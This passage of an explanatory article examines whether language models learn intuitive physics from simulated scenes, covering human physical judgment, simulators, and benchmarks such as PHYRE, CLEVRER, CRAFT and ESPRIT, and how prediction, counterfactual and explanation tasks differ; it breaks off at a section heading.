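# Whether language models learn intuitive physics from simulated scenes, and how explanation tasks test it

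## What is intuitive physics, and what does a simulated scene give a model to learn from?

Intuitive physics is the everyday ability to judge quickly, without calculation, how objects will move, fall, collide or stay put. People use it when they notice that a stack of plates is about to topple or step out of the way of a rolling ball. Researchers in artificial intelligence want machines to have this ability too, and physics simulators can readily supply examples to learn from. A physics simulator is a program that computes, step by step, how objects in a virtual scene move under given laws. It can produce as many scenes as researchers want, with the right answer for each. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn mostly from text that people wrote, and researchers have tested whether simulated scenes can add a usable grasp of how things move. This is hard to determine because a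 language model can write a fluent account of a collision with or without anything like physical reasoning.

### How psychologists study it

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes people's physical judgment as fast and automatic but prone to systematic error. Around 1980, researchers focused mostly on the errors. In a classic study, psychologists showed people a drawing of a ball rolling through a spiral tube and asked them to draw its path after it left the tube. Many, including physics students, drew a path that kept curving. The ball actually goes straight, because nothing outside the tube pushes it sideways. Later work found that such mistakes mostly disappear when people watch realistic moving scenes instead of looking at sketches, which is some evidence against the view that people simply hold a wrong theory of motion.

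*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposes an explanation for both the competence and the errors: the mind works somewhat like a video game engine. On this account, the mind builds a rough three-dimensional model of the scene and moves it forward in short steps. It repeats this a few times from slightly different starting positions, because eyesight leaves the exact positions uncertain, then tallies the outcomes to reach a judgment.

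To test this, they showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each tower would fall. They then ran a simulator on the same towers, shifting the blocks at random by about a fifth of a block's shorter side and adding a push no stronger than a light tap. The average share of blocks that fell in these noisy runs correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings. Without the noise, the simulator gave the physically correct outcome, but the correlation dropped to 0.64. People's answers matched the true outcome only 66% of the time. One tower would have stayed up, but almost any small displacement would have brought it down. It was among the least stable towers both in people's ratings and in the noisy simulation.

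Battaglia and colleagues chose the noise settings to fit these ratings, so the 0.92 alone is weak evidence. A second experiment provides better evidence because they kept the same settings and asked people a new question, which way a tower would fall. The simulation's prediction was within 45 degrees of people's average answer for 89% of the towers.

A process that needs less computation could also produce many right answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a rule of thumb, "if it's tall, it'll fall." Battaglia and colleagues tested combinations of such visible features, including on towers of equal height, but these predicted people's ratings less well than the simulation did. Other findings challenge the simulation account, though. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a 2023 review, points out that people overrate the effect of mass on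 falling speed even for real objects they can handle. Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) reported that the psychologists Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman found a severe limit on how much motion people can imagine. Their participants watched bouncing balls vanish and judged when each would have hit the ground. They did well with one ball but poorly with two, even when offered a cash reward. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mentally simulate ten tumbling blocks, at least if every block moves at once.

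Brain recordings support the idea that people predict how objects will move. Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, studied two people with electrodes implanted in a region at the top of the brain. One of them watched videos of an object heading towards another. In cells that had also responded more strongly to physical tasks, including ones with block towers, activity distinguished hits from misses about 400 milliseconds before contact, and the pattern generalized between rolled and thrown objects. The finding doesn't show whether the brain simulates the motion step by step or uses a quicker method, and psychologists have reached no consensus.

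Infants cannot rate what they see, so developmental psychologists measure surprise. They show an infant two similar events, one of them impossible, and time how long the infant looks at each. By 2.5 months, infants look longer when an object disappears behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them. Psychologists still disagree about why. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes the competing explanations, including that infants are responding to something in the stimulus rather than to a violated expectation about objects.

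Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, applied this test to PLATO, a neural network they trained on simulated videos to predict the next frame. They used its prediction error as the measure of surprise. They made the impossible videos by cutting and rejoining possible ones, so both kinds contained the same frames and even the same pairs of neighbouring frames, and no single frame could show which videos were impossible. PLATO's error was reliably higher for impossible events across all five concepts tested, and training on the equivalent of 28 hours of video was enough for a robust effect. Comparison networks that encoded the scene as a whole, without separate objects, performed at chance. The researchers gave PLATO the outline of every object, so it didn't have to learn to find objects itself.

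### What a simulator computes

A physics simulator predicts how a scene will unfold, as Battaglia and colleagues think people roughly do, but it uses exact starting positions and thousands of small calculations. MuJoCo, a simulator popular in robotics, repeatedly computes accelerations from the current state of the scene, then advances the state and the clock by one time step. Box2D's *Simulation*, a manual page for a free engine behind many two-dimensional games, recommends a fixed step of a thirtieth of a second or less and describes a sixtieth as good enough for most purposes. Where two shapes touch, the engine calculates the force that keeps them from sinking into each other and a friction force proportional to it. Another number sets the bounce, usually between 0, where a dropped ball stays on the table, and 1, where the collision is perfectly elastic and the ball leaves as fast as it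 arrived. The simulation trace is the record of positions, velocities and contacts at every step.

A scene with three blocks on a flat floor can be worked out by hand. A red block sliding at 2 m/s hits a resting green block of equal mass, head-on and elastically. Total momentum and kinetic energy are the same before and after the collision, so with equal masses the two new speeds must add up to 2 and their squares to 4. Only 0 and 2 satisfy both conditions, so red stops and green leaves at 2 m/s. With a friction coefficient of 0.2 and gravity at 10 m/s², friction slows green at 0.2 × 10 = 2 m/s², and green would stop after v²/2a = 4/4 = 1 m. A blue block stands 0.8 m away, so green hits it at about 0.9 m/s.

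Here is a thinned-out trace of those events. At sixty steps a second the full version has some 33 rows between the two collisions.

| Time after impact (s) | Red's speed (m/s) | Green's speed (m/s) | Distance green has moved (m) | Contact between blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just before 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | none |
| just after 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | red and green |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.44 | none |
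| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | none |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 | green and blue |

A model can also receive the same scene as an image, a list of events or a sentence. An image of the starting position shows three coloured squares on a line. The model could measure the gap between green and blue, but a still image contains no speed or friction coefficient, so it can't show on its own whether green reaches blue. The list of events would be "red hits green, red stops, green slides, green hits blue", which keeps the order but leaves out the numbers. The sentence might be "Green reached blue because red knocked it forward and friction did not stop it in time."

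The sentence contains a causal claim, marked by "because", that appears in no row of the table. A trace records only one run, so checking the claim requires running the simulator again with something changed. If the red block mattered, green will stay put when the block is removed. If friction mattered as described, green will stop short when the coefficient is raised (at 0.3, after 0.67 m). Researchers can do such reruns with very little effort, which is a large part of a simulator's appeal. They can also use one scene for very different tasks, from predicting the touch to explaining it.

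The "right answer" that comes with each scene is the simulator's approximation. Box2D updates motion with a simple stepwise method, partly for speed and partly because some of the equations have no known exact solution. The method computes the new speed first and uses it for the whole step, so a slowing block always stops slightly short. With steps of a sixtieth of a second, green stops after 0.983 m instead of 1 m. Splitting each step into four, as recommended in the manual, brings this to 0.996 m. The difference doesn't matter with blue at 0.8 m, but with blue at 0.99 m the coarser setting records a miss where the textbook formula gives a touch. A model trained on enough borderline scenes would learn the engine's errors along with the physics. These errors are at least repeatable, because the same program with the same input reproduces the same run.

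### PHYRE, a world of ball puzzles

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulator of this sort, Box2D, to test physical reasoning. Its two-dimensional world has constant downward gravity and a small amount of friction, and it contains balls, bars, sticks and jars, some fixed in place and others free to move. In every puzzle, the goal is to make two particular objects touch for at least three seconds, which they would not do without the player's action. The player adds one ball, choosing its position and size, then lets the simulation run without interfering further. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the player tries again. A harder tier of puzzles requires two balls.

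In PHYRE, a computer player receives a coarse image of 256 by 256 cells, in which colour marks each object's role. It does not receive masses or velocities, since a human looking at the scene would not get them either. The task requires no language, although other researchers later collected written explanations of PHYRE scenes.

Each puzzle comes from a template, which fixes the general design and the goal, such as getting a ball past an obstacle and into a jar. Each template produces 100 puzzles with different sizes, positions and angles, and each tier has 25 templates. Bakhtin and colleagues tested their computer players on new puzzles from the templates used in training and, as a harder test, on puzzles from templates not used in training.

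The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when puzzles are solved in fewer attempts. It is a weighted average of the percentage solved within k attempts, for k from 1 to 100, with weight log(k+1) − log(k), so the first ten attempts carry about half of the total weight. The best method that did not keep learning during the test was a neural network trained on 100,000 simulated ball placements per training puzzle. It learned to estimate, from the picture and a proposed placement, whether the placement would achieve the goal. On the one-ball tier, it scored 77.6 on familiar templates and 36.8 on new ones. Random placement scored 13.7 and 13.0, so the new templates were about as easy to solve by luck. Most of what the network had learned was specific to the templates it had trained on. Letting it keep learning from its own attempts during the test raised its score on new templates to 56.2.

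### Training, transfer and shortcuts

That network started small and was trained only on puzzles. A language model first goes through pretraining, a long phase in which its developers train it to continue enormous amounts of text. They introduce simulated scenes later, usually by one of two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training to reproduce given correct answers. Researchers pair a scene with the answer they want, such as the first rows of the table above with "yes, green will touch blue", and adjust the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to write exactly that. The simulator supplies the facts, but a person or program has to put them into words, and the model learns that wording too.

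In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts rather than from written answers. The simulator runs each attempt to check whether it succeeds, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This requires some attempts to succeed. On PHYRE's two-ball tier, only 0.3% of random placements solve a puzzle, and when Bakhtin and colleagues tried two standard reinforcement learning methods, training was too unstable to beat random play. A model that already makes sensible guesses would have many more successes to learn from at the start.

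Either method can raise a score on the training scenes, but the interesting result is transfer, meaning better performance on tasks or scenes that differ from those trained on. Transfer usually fails because the model has learned a shortcut, a regularity that gives right answers in the training scenes without the physical rule. Suppose a researcher generates ten thousand versions of the sliding blocks, varying the colours and the gap to the last block, but always starting the middle block at 2 m/s with the same friction. A model could answer all of them by checking whether the gap is under a metre. More scenes of the same kind would not expose this shortcut, but a scene with a starting speed of 3 m/s and a gap of 1.5 m would. The block can now slide 2.25 m, so the right answer is "yes", but the shortcut gives "no".

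For PHYRE, Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately built a player that ignores the picture. It memorised which ball placements had solved the most training puzzles and tried them in that order on new templates. It scored 18.5, against 13.0 for random placement, and did better in all ten ways of splitting the templates. The margin is small, but it shows that a player can beat chance without seeing the scene. A score above chance is therefore weak evidence of physical understanding, and comparing a model with a player that cannot see the scene is more informative than comparing it with random placement.

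### What the model had already read

PLATO was trained on simulated videos, and there was little doubt that everything it knew about how objects move, apart from the object outlines, came from them. The source is harder to identify in a pretrained language model. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) note in *From Word Models to World Models* that such models generally train on orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. That text includes physics textbooks, worked exercises, forum arguments about billiards, and many stories in which somebody drops a glass. The sliding-block scene is close to a standard school problem, so a model that correctly predicts that red stops and green moves off at 2 m/s may have learned to do so from the ten thousand simulated collisions in its fine-tuning data or from a chapter on momentum in its pretraining text.

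At a minimum, then, a study needs the same model's score on the same questions before it saw any simulated scenes. Even this baseline can mislead. Wong and colleagues also observe that the language models of their time could do well on one set of problems and then fail completely after a trivial change. A low score before training may therefore reflect an unfamiliar layout, such as a table of coordinates instead of prose, and the later gain may come from learning the layout. A stricter study would fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same number of tables in the same format, but with the physics scrambled so that the green object sometimes stops dead and sometimes speeds up for no reason. If both copies improve by the same amount on properly simulated scenes, the simulator's physics added nothing that the test could detect.

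## How does explaining a scene differ from predicting what happens in it?

The same scene can be used for different tasks. In the sliding-block scene, red hits green at 2 m/s, and green slides 0.8 m across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2 and touches blue. In a prediction task, a model is shown the start of the scene and has to predict what will happen. In an explanation task, it is given what happened and has to explain why. For a counterfactual question, it has to work out what would have happened if one thing in the scene had been different, and in an action task, it has to work out what to do to reach a given goal.

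| Task | The model receives | It must supply | Score from guessing | Open shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: will green touch blue? | Positions, red's speed, friction | The outcome (yes) | 50% | Say "yes" whenever the gap is under a metre |
| Explanation: why did green touch blue? | The same, plus the fact that they touched and perhaps the whole trace | A cause | 50% per option in a balanced list; no fixed level for free text | List who touched whom, in order |
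| Counterfactual: what if friction had been 0.3? | The whole trace and the change | The outcome of a run that never took place (green stops after 0.67 m, no contact) | 50% for contact or no contact | Say that any change reverses the outcome |
| Action: what is the least speed at which red must hit green? | Positions, friction and the goal | A number (about 1.8 m/s) | 5%, if guesses spread evenly from 0 to 4 m/s and an error of 0.1 m/s is allowed | Reuse the answer to a similar scene |

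The stopping-distance formula gives the minimum speed. To cover 0.8 m, green needs v² = 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2, so v is about 1.8 m/s, and in an elastic collision between equal masses, red must hit green at that same speed. If any speed that works counted as correct, a model could answer "100 m/s" in every scene.

The explanation "red hit green, which slid into blue" is true, and most readers would accept it, but a model can copy it from the list of contacts without understanding friction. A model that treated every floor as perfectly slippery would write the same sentence, and would be wrong only on the counterfactual question, where it would predict that green still reaches blue. Adding "and friction did not stop it in time" helps less than it seems to, because a model can attach that clause to every scene in which one object slides across a rough floor and reaches another.

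### Explanation as a search through past collisions

In *CLEVRER*, Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) simulated cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a flat tabletop. They generated 20,000 five-second videos and asked four kinds of question about the same videos, over 300,000 questions in total. Descriptive questions ask about what is visible, such as how many metal objects are moving when the video ends. Predictive questions ask about the next two seconds, which they simulated but did not show. Counterfactual questions typically remove one object and ask which events would then happen. Explanatory questions ask which objects or events were responsible for an event, such as a particular collision.

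A program worked out the explanatory answers from a graph of events. In this graph, each collision is linked to the next event involving either of its two objects. One event is responsible for another if a chain of these links leads from the first to the second. An object is responsible for an event if it takes part in that event or in any event responsible for it. In the sliding-block scene, the collision of red and green is responsible for the collision of green and blue, because green took part in both. The program doesn't check whether the outcome would have been different without the earlier collision. Friction can't be an answer, because the graph contains only objects and events.

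Explanatory and counterfactual questions have up to four options, and the model has to judge each one right or wrong. Predictive questions have two options. Yi and colleagues report the share of options judged correctly and the share of questions with every option judged correctly. Random guessing gets half of the options right for every question type, but the share of questions it gets fully right depends on the number of options, so the per-option score is fairer for comparing question types.

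Yi and colleagues tested small networks trained on CLEVRER, not general-purpose language models. One, an LSTM, read the question without seeing the video. TVQA+ was adapted from a network for answering questions about television clips. MAC comes from research on questions about still images, and its V+ version also received the outline and properties of every object. In NS-DR, which they built themselves, one network finds the objects, another predicts how they move, a third translates the question into a small program, and ordinary code runs that program on the resulting list of objects and events.

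| System | Descriptive (%) | Predictive (%, option / whole question) | Explanatory (%, option / whole question) | Counterfactual (%, option / whole question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.2 | 50.7 / 25.5 | 50.1 / 8.1 | 50.1 / 10.3 |
| LSTM, question only | 34.7 | 50.6 / 23.2 | 59.7 / 13.6 | 53.8 / 3.1 |
| TVQA+ | 72.0 | 70.3 / 48.9 | 63.3 / 23.7 | 53.9 / 4.1 |
| MAC (V) | 85.6 | 51.0 / 16.5 | 59.5 / 12.5 | 54.6 / 13.7 |
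| MAC (V+) | 86.4 | 59.7 / 42.9 | 70.5 / 22.3 | 63.5 / 25.1 |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 82.9 / 68.7 | 87.6 / 79.6 | 74.1 / 42.2 |

NS-DR did best on explanation, less well on prediction and worst on counterfactuals, largely because of how it was built. To answer an explanatory question, it goes back through the collisions in the video using code that its programmers wrote to follow causal chains. To answer a counterfactual question, it has to use its learned physics to simulate the scene without one of the objects, and errors build up during the simulation.

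The systems that had to learn from examples what "responsible" means don't show the same order. TVQA+ did better on prediction than on explanation, while MAC (V+) did the reverse. Without seeing any video, the LSTM judged 59.7% of explanatory options correctly, as good as the plain version of MAC, but it was at chance on prediction. So the wording of the explanatory questions contained clues to the answers. A likely reason is that an event sharing an object with the event in question is more often part of its causal chain.

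TVQA+ answered 48.9% of whole predictive questions correctly, compared with 25.5% for random guessing, but guessing could do as well if it exploited a pattern in the answer options. Yi and colleagues also tried giving the same answer to every option, which got 50.0% of predictive options right and 0.0% of whole questions. This is possible only if practically every question has one right option and one wrong one. Anyone who noticed that could score 50% by picking one option at random and marking the other wrong.

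Later systems did much better. *Think before You Simulate* (Ishay, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes large gains by Aloe, a single network without a separate physics module. VRDP, which estimates each object's mass and velocity and feeds them to a physics engine, scored slightly lower than an improved Aloe overall, but not on counterfactual questions.

Ishay and colleagues then set a new best result on CLEVRER by simulating less. In one of their examples, cyan hits green at frame 30, green hits blue at frame 55, and purple hits cyan at frame 100. If blue were removed, everything would go exactly as in the video until frame 55. After that, only green's path would change, so there is no need to simulate cyan and purple unless green now runs into one of them. Their method reads the collision of purple and cyan straight from the video. A simulation started from the first frame missed that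 collision because its small errors had added up by frame 100. A model can therefore score well on some of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions by using what happened in the video, without imagining an alternative.

### What people count as a cause

CLEVRER's rule gives odd answers by everyday standards. If a grey block brushes against the green object and slows it a little, but green still reaches the blue object, then under the rule grey is responsible for the contact between green and blue, even though it made that contact less likely. If grey was instead about to cut across green's path and a yellow block knocked it away, green reached blue because of yellow, but the rule excludes yellow because no chain of collisions connects it to green.

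Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, propose that people judge causes by comparing what happened with what would have happened. In their experiments, people watched clips of colliding billiard balls and rated how far ball A had caused ball B to go through a gate, or had prevented it. The central quantity in their model is

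P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove C)

Here S is everything that happened in the clip, C is the candidate cause (ball A), e is the actual outcome (B went through the gate), and e′ is the outcome with C taken away. The model removes ball A and runs the scene again many times. From the moment A would have hit B, it nudges B's direction at random at every step to represent a person's uncertainty about where B would have gone. If B misses the gate in 70 of 100 runs, the probability that A made the difference is 0.7.

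Gerstenberg and colleagues tested whether people judge causes by considering what would otherwise have happened, or only by what they saw, such as how hard the balls collided. They made pairs of clips that showed identical events but differed in what would have happened without ball A. People's ratings differed greatly within these pairs. Any rule that uses only the events in the video, as CLEVRER's does, must give the same answer for both clips.

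The model considers more than whether a cause made the difference between the outcome happening and not happening. If B was already heading for the gate and A only changed its path, A still affected how B got there, and people give it some causal credit for that. The full model also considers whether a cause would have been enough by itself and how robustly it produced the outcome. *How, whether, why* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2015), which presented an earlier version of the model, found that ratings of two candidate balls rose with several of these factors. Yi and colleagues cite the paper as an inspiration for CLEVRER, but their answer key doesn't use its test.

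The difference shows up in scores on CLEVRER-Humans, a later dataset whose answers come from people's causal judgments. The survey *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) reports that Aloe got 26.9% of the questions right and people got 71.4%. Aloe had learned to answer the original CLEVRER questions well, but that evidently wasn't enough to reproduce what people mean by a cause. People also fell short of 100%, so even they don't fully agree with an answer key made from other people's judgments.

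### Causing, enabling and preventing

*CRAFT* (Ates, Atesoglu and colleagues, 2020) uses Box2D to simulate 10,000 ten-second videos of objects falling and colliding among ramps, platforms and baskets. For each video, it also simulates versions with one object removed. Its answer key uses the differences between these versions and the original to identify what each object changed.

The causal questions distinguish causing, enabling and preventing, based on a theory of how people use causal verbs. An object that starts out moving counts as "intending" to do what it does. If it succeeds only because of a second object, the second object enabled it. If it would have succeeded without the second object, but didn't, the second object prevented it. If the first object was at rest and the second object made it move, the second object caused it to move. In the sliding-block scene, red caused green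 to reach blue, because green was standing still. If green had already been sliding towards blue, but too slowly to reach it, red would have enabled it.

On scene layouts that the models had not trained on, a network that read only the question scored 52.5% on causal questions and 56.2% on counterfactual questions. These were the best scores among trained networks that weren't given a written account of the video. Always giving the most common answer of the right type scored 49.3% on causal questions and 47.2% on counterfactual ones. What the other networks had learned from watching videos did not help them answer these questions in a new layout.

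Ates and colleagues then gave a language model, BERT, a written list of the events in each video along with the question. They trained it in the same way, and they also asked people a sample of the questions.

| Answering new-layout questions | Descriptive (%) | Counterfactual (%) | Causal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network that watched video | 42.9 | 55.1 | 51.9 |
| BERT with a written event list | 91.3 | 79.3 | 66.3 |
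| People (questions from the whole dataset) | 87.5 | 83.1 | 71.3 |

Much of the networks' trouble was with perceiving the scene, since a written list of events removed most of it. BERT scored 79.3% on counterfactual questions even though the list covered only what had actually happened. Removing an object that never came near the basket doesn't change what lands in it, and a list of collisions can be enough to work that out. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled questions about actual events better than counterfactual ones, so wherever the removal could not have affected the answer, Ishay and colleagues had the models answer from what had actually happened, which raised accuracy significantly.

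The causal questions were hardest for both BERT and people, even though every video shows the outcome. To answer one, a person has to know what happened, work out what would have happened without the object, and then decide which verb fits. Some of the human errors may come from the choice of verb. A person can correctly picture what happens with and without the object and still not think that a ball with some initial speed "intended" to reach the basket.

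CRAFT's counterfactual questions are also easier than they might have been. In early trials, people did badly on scenes where a tiny change led to a very different result. Ates and colleagues shifted the objects slightly and removed the questions whose answers changed.

### People can act on physics that they cannot draw

People's failure at one kind of task is a poor guide to how they will do at another, even when the physics is identical. Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, showed students a ball swinging on a cord that was about to be cut and gave them three tasks that all depended on the ball's path after the cut. The students moved a bucket to catch the ball, chose when to cut the cord so that the ball fell into a fixed bucket, and drew the ball's path on paper.

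The students' average catches and releases matched a model of Newtonian physics with some uncertainty added, with correlations of 0.988 and 0.998. The model described 24 of the 32 students analysed better than any of the mistaken rules the researchers tried. Only seven students drew paths roughly consistent with the model, and only two got all four drawings right. A student's drawings barely predicted where that student put the bucket (an average correlation of 0.17), but their catches predicted their other catches fairly well (0.52).

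The drawing task used still pictures, which might have caused the errors, since people make fewer mistakes about curved tubes when they watch the ball move. Smith and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 67 students, about half of whom saw the pendulum swing before they drew. Watching it changed those students' drawings because it showed them how fast the ball was going, but the researchers found no sign that they were using better physics. The difficulty seems to be in drawing the path. Explaining in words is different from drawing, so the result doesn't settle how well these students would have explained the scene, but it does show that people who act correctly on a scene can still draw the wrong path.

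People can also know enough to explain a motion correctly and still expect something else. Kozhevnikov and Hegarty (2001), in *Impetus beliefs as default heuristics*, compared what people believe about motion with what they unthinkingly expect. They used a well-known effect in which people remember a moving object that vanishes as having got slightly further than it did. For rising objects, the overshoot was larger when the object was small, as though a push carried small things upwards more easily. This fits the old idea of impetus, a force that an object receives from a push and that gradually runs out. People who knew the relevant Newtonian principles showed this pattern too.

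### When is explanation the harder task?

How hard a question is depends on how much information it provides. "What pushed green into blue?" is easier than predicting the contact, because the contact is already known and the collision that led to it is in the trace. "Which of these things mattered?" requires imagining alternatives. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, lists what this takes: a model of how the world works, the ability to change something in it, and the ability to run it forward. Unlike prediction, picking out the causes that mattered requires a change for every candidate. If a language model gets each alternative run right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all of four candidates right only 66% of the time.

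Hindsight makes some counterfactuals easier to judge. *What would have happened?* describes an experiment with billiard balls A and B and a gate blocked by an object that sometimes moved out of the way and sometimes stayed. People judged either whether B would go through if A weren't there, or whether B would have gone through if A hadn't been there. Their answers differed because someone looking back can take into account what the block did. A second experiment found that the backward-looking judgments were needed to explain what people called a cause. A counterfactual can therefore be easier than a prediction when the video already shows most of what matters, but harder when the change alters everything that follows.

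A correct list of events also leaves out much of the physics that determines how things move. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, gave nine openly available video generators the opening image of a simulated chain reaction and had them produce the rest. When the prompt described only the starting scene, the region where things moved overlapped with the simulator's by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.04 when the timing had to match as well. When the prompt spelled out the whole chain of events, the generators got more of the events right, but the motion remained poor. These models make videos, so the result isn't direct evidence about models that write text.

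Someone who explains a scene in their own words must also choose what to mention. Gerstenberg and colleagues point out that people say a struck match caused a forest fire and leave out the oxygen, a choice their own model doesn't explain. Green reached blue because red hit green, but also because the floor was level and nobody picked green up. An explanation could also say that, at this speed and distance, green reaches blue only if the friction coefficient is no more than 0.25, which would be much harder to copy from a list of contacts. Two more runs would check this condition. With a coefficient of 0.24, green could slide 0.83 m and touches blue, and with 0.26 it stops short after 0.77 m.

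## What happened when models were trained to explain simulated scenes?

To explain a scene, a model has to choose which events to mention and then put them into words. In *ESPRIT*, Rajani, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained separate models for these two jobs. They used solved PHYRE puzzles, in which a red ball added at the start sets off a chain of events that ends with two target objects touching. From the simulator's record of each run, their system had to describe the starting scene and explain how the ball led to the solution.

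The models are long obsolete (the language model dates from 2018), so the scores show only what those models did. But anyone grading written explanations still faces the problems this study had.

### Picking the collisions that matter

Rajani and colleagues found solutions to 2,441 of PHYRE's 2,500 one-ball puzzles. They left out the other 59, which might have taken too many tries to solve. They ran each solution for up to 1,000 time steps, about 16 seconds, and recorded every collision. Runs averaged 14 objects and 54 collisions.

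For each collision, they stored the position, velocity and rotation of both objects. They also counted separations, such as a ball rolling off a bar. They recorded nothing else, reasoning that gravity and friction always show up as a cause or an effect of some collision. This makes the record much shorter but leaves out some of the physics. If the sliding-block scene had a friction coefficient of 0.3, the green block would stop before it reached the blue one. A list of collisions between the blocks would show red hitting green, but not the slowing down that explains why green never hit blue.

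Next, workers hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, marked the pivotal events. A collision was pivotal if it resulted from the placement of the red ball and was necessary for reaching the goal. In the sliding-block scene, suppose the player adds the red block. Its collision with the green block is pivotal. If green then brushed against a grey block on its way to blue, that collision would result from the player's action but wouldn't be necessary. If blue had earlier dropped into place from a shelf, its landing might be necessary but would have happened without red. The workers marked about 7 of the 54 collisions in each run.

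Workers then watched an animation of the run, looked at pictures of the pivotal collisions, and wrote the two texts. Descriptions of the starting scene averaged 36 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and accounts of the events averaged 45.

The workers judged by eye whether a collision was necessary, which is a counterfactual question. A simulator could check their answers by letting the two objects pass through each other at that moment and then running the rest of the scene. The results may well differ from people's judgments. *CLEVRER-Humans* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the dataset of people's causal judgments mentioned earlier, compared such judgments with a counterfactual test on 50 CLEVRER videos. The test removed the objects involved in the first of two events. Only 54% of the pairs that people judged to be cause and effect also counted as such in the test. Because it removed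 whole objects instead of single collisions, the figure doesn't carry over directly to ESPRIT. Still, it's safest to read "pivotal" in ESPRIT as "looked necessary to someone watching".

### How good was the event picker?

Rajani and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out the pivotal collisions. It received 13 numbers for each collision: the time step, plus the shape, rotation, two position coordinates and two velocity components of each of the two objects. They tried a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a small three-layer neural network.

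The 13 numbers don't include the goal or the objects' colours, so the classifier had no direct way to tell which ball the player had added or which two objects had to touch. It also classified each collision separately, without the events that led up to it. It couldn't determine whether a collision followed from the action or was necessary for the goal, but it could learn when and where pivotal collisions tend to happen. The time step was the most important input to the decision tree.

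The neural network's reported F1 score was 0.90, and the decision tree's was 0.87. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged collisions that really are pivotal, with recall R, the share of pivotal collisions that get flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The baseline figures that Rajani and colleagues printed beside the high score of 0.90 look odd. The baseline flags every collision as pivotal, and 893 of the 6,893 test collisions were pivotal, so it should have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.13 and an F1 of 0.23. The printed figures are a recall of 0.11, a precision of 0.01 and an F1 of 0.02.

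A different way of calculating the scores would explain these figures. Some software scores the pivotal and non-pivotal classes separately, then averages the two scores, weighted by each class's share of the cases. A baseline that flags every collision as pivotal scores zero on the non-pivotal class. If 11% of the collisions were pivotal, the weighted averages would exactly match the printed values. The test set's actual share is 13%, which would give slightly higher values.

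If the other rows use the same weighting, a classifier could score well just by recognising non-pivotal collisions, which make up 87% of the test set. Here is how three hypothetical classifiers would score.

| Imaginary classifier | F1 for pivotal collisions | Class-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every collision | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Flags no collision | 0 | 0.81 |
| Finds 420 of the 893 pivotal collisions, with 140 false alarms | 0.58 | 0.90 |

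The last one would also match the network's reported precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.91, so the real network may have missed about half of the pivotal collisions. This inference rests on one strange row, which could contain a mistake. If it does, 0.90 might be an ordinary F1 score, and the network may have been very good.

Even though the tasks differ, the result from CLEVRER-Humans gives some reason to doubt that 13 numbers about a single collision are enough to reproduce people's judgments almost perfectly. Mao and colleagues trained several networks directly on people's causal judgments, and the best got 34.2% of whole questions right. Always answering "no" would have scored 30.1%. Those networks had a harder job, because they had to understand videos and written questions, and they had only 1,076 questions to train on, while the ESPRIT classifier had 59,179 collisions.

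### Turning a table into a paragraph

Rajani and colleagues compared two kinds of model for generating the text. The first was a table-to-text model, a neural network that turns rows of data into prose. They started with one that other researchers had trained to write long reports of basketball games from the statistics, then trained it further on the PHYRE tables and the workers' texts.

Each record in the table connects a value to an object and a property. One record, for example, gives 76 as the green ball's horizontal position at the start. The model keeps a summary of each object, in the form of a list of numbers, and updates it while writing:

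new summary = (1 − δ) × old summary + δ × proposed change

The model calculates δ, a number between 0 and 1, from the text so far and the old summary. The closer δ is to 1, the more the proposed change replaces the old summary. This helps the model keep track of each object over several sentences. To choose the next word, the model determines which objects matter at that point and which of their records to use.

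The table-to-text model came in two versions. AVG starts generating text from the average of all the records, which loses their order. BiLSTM first processes the records forwards and backwards, so its representation of each record also reflects the ones before and after it. Rajani and colleagues included BiLSTM because the order of events matters in a simulation.

The other kind of model was GPT, an early language model from OpenAI. For the starting scene, the researchers gave it a list of objects with simple attributes, such as "small red dynamic ball", and trained it to continue with the worker's description. For the events, they gave it a description of the starting scene followed by "The red ball is placed and", and trained it to write the rest.

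Rajani and colleagues first scored the results automatically by comparing them with the workers' texts. For the accounts of events, GPT scored highest on BLEU-1, which is based on shared single words, with 24.3 against 20.5 for AVG and 20.4 for BiLSTM. On BLEU-2, which also takes pairs of neighbouring words into account, GPT scored only 3.9, against 15.9 for AVG and 15.5 for BiLSTM. GPT had evidently learned which words appear in such accounts, but not how to put them together. The researchers considered all these scores crude, so they also asked people to use the texts.

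### What could readers do with the descriptions?

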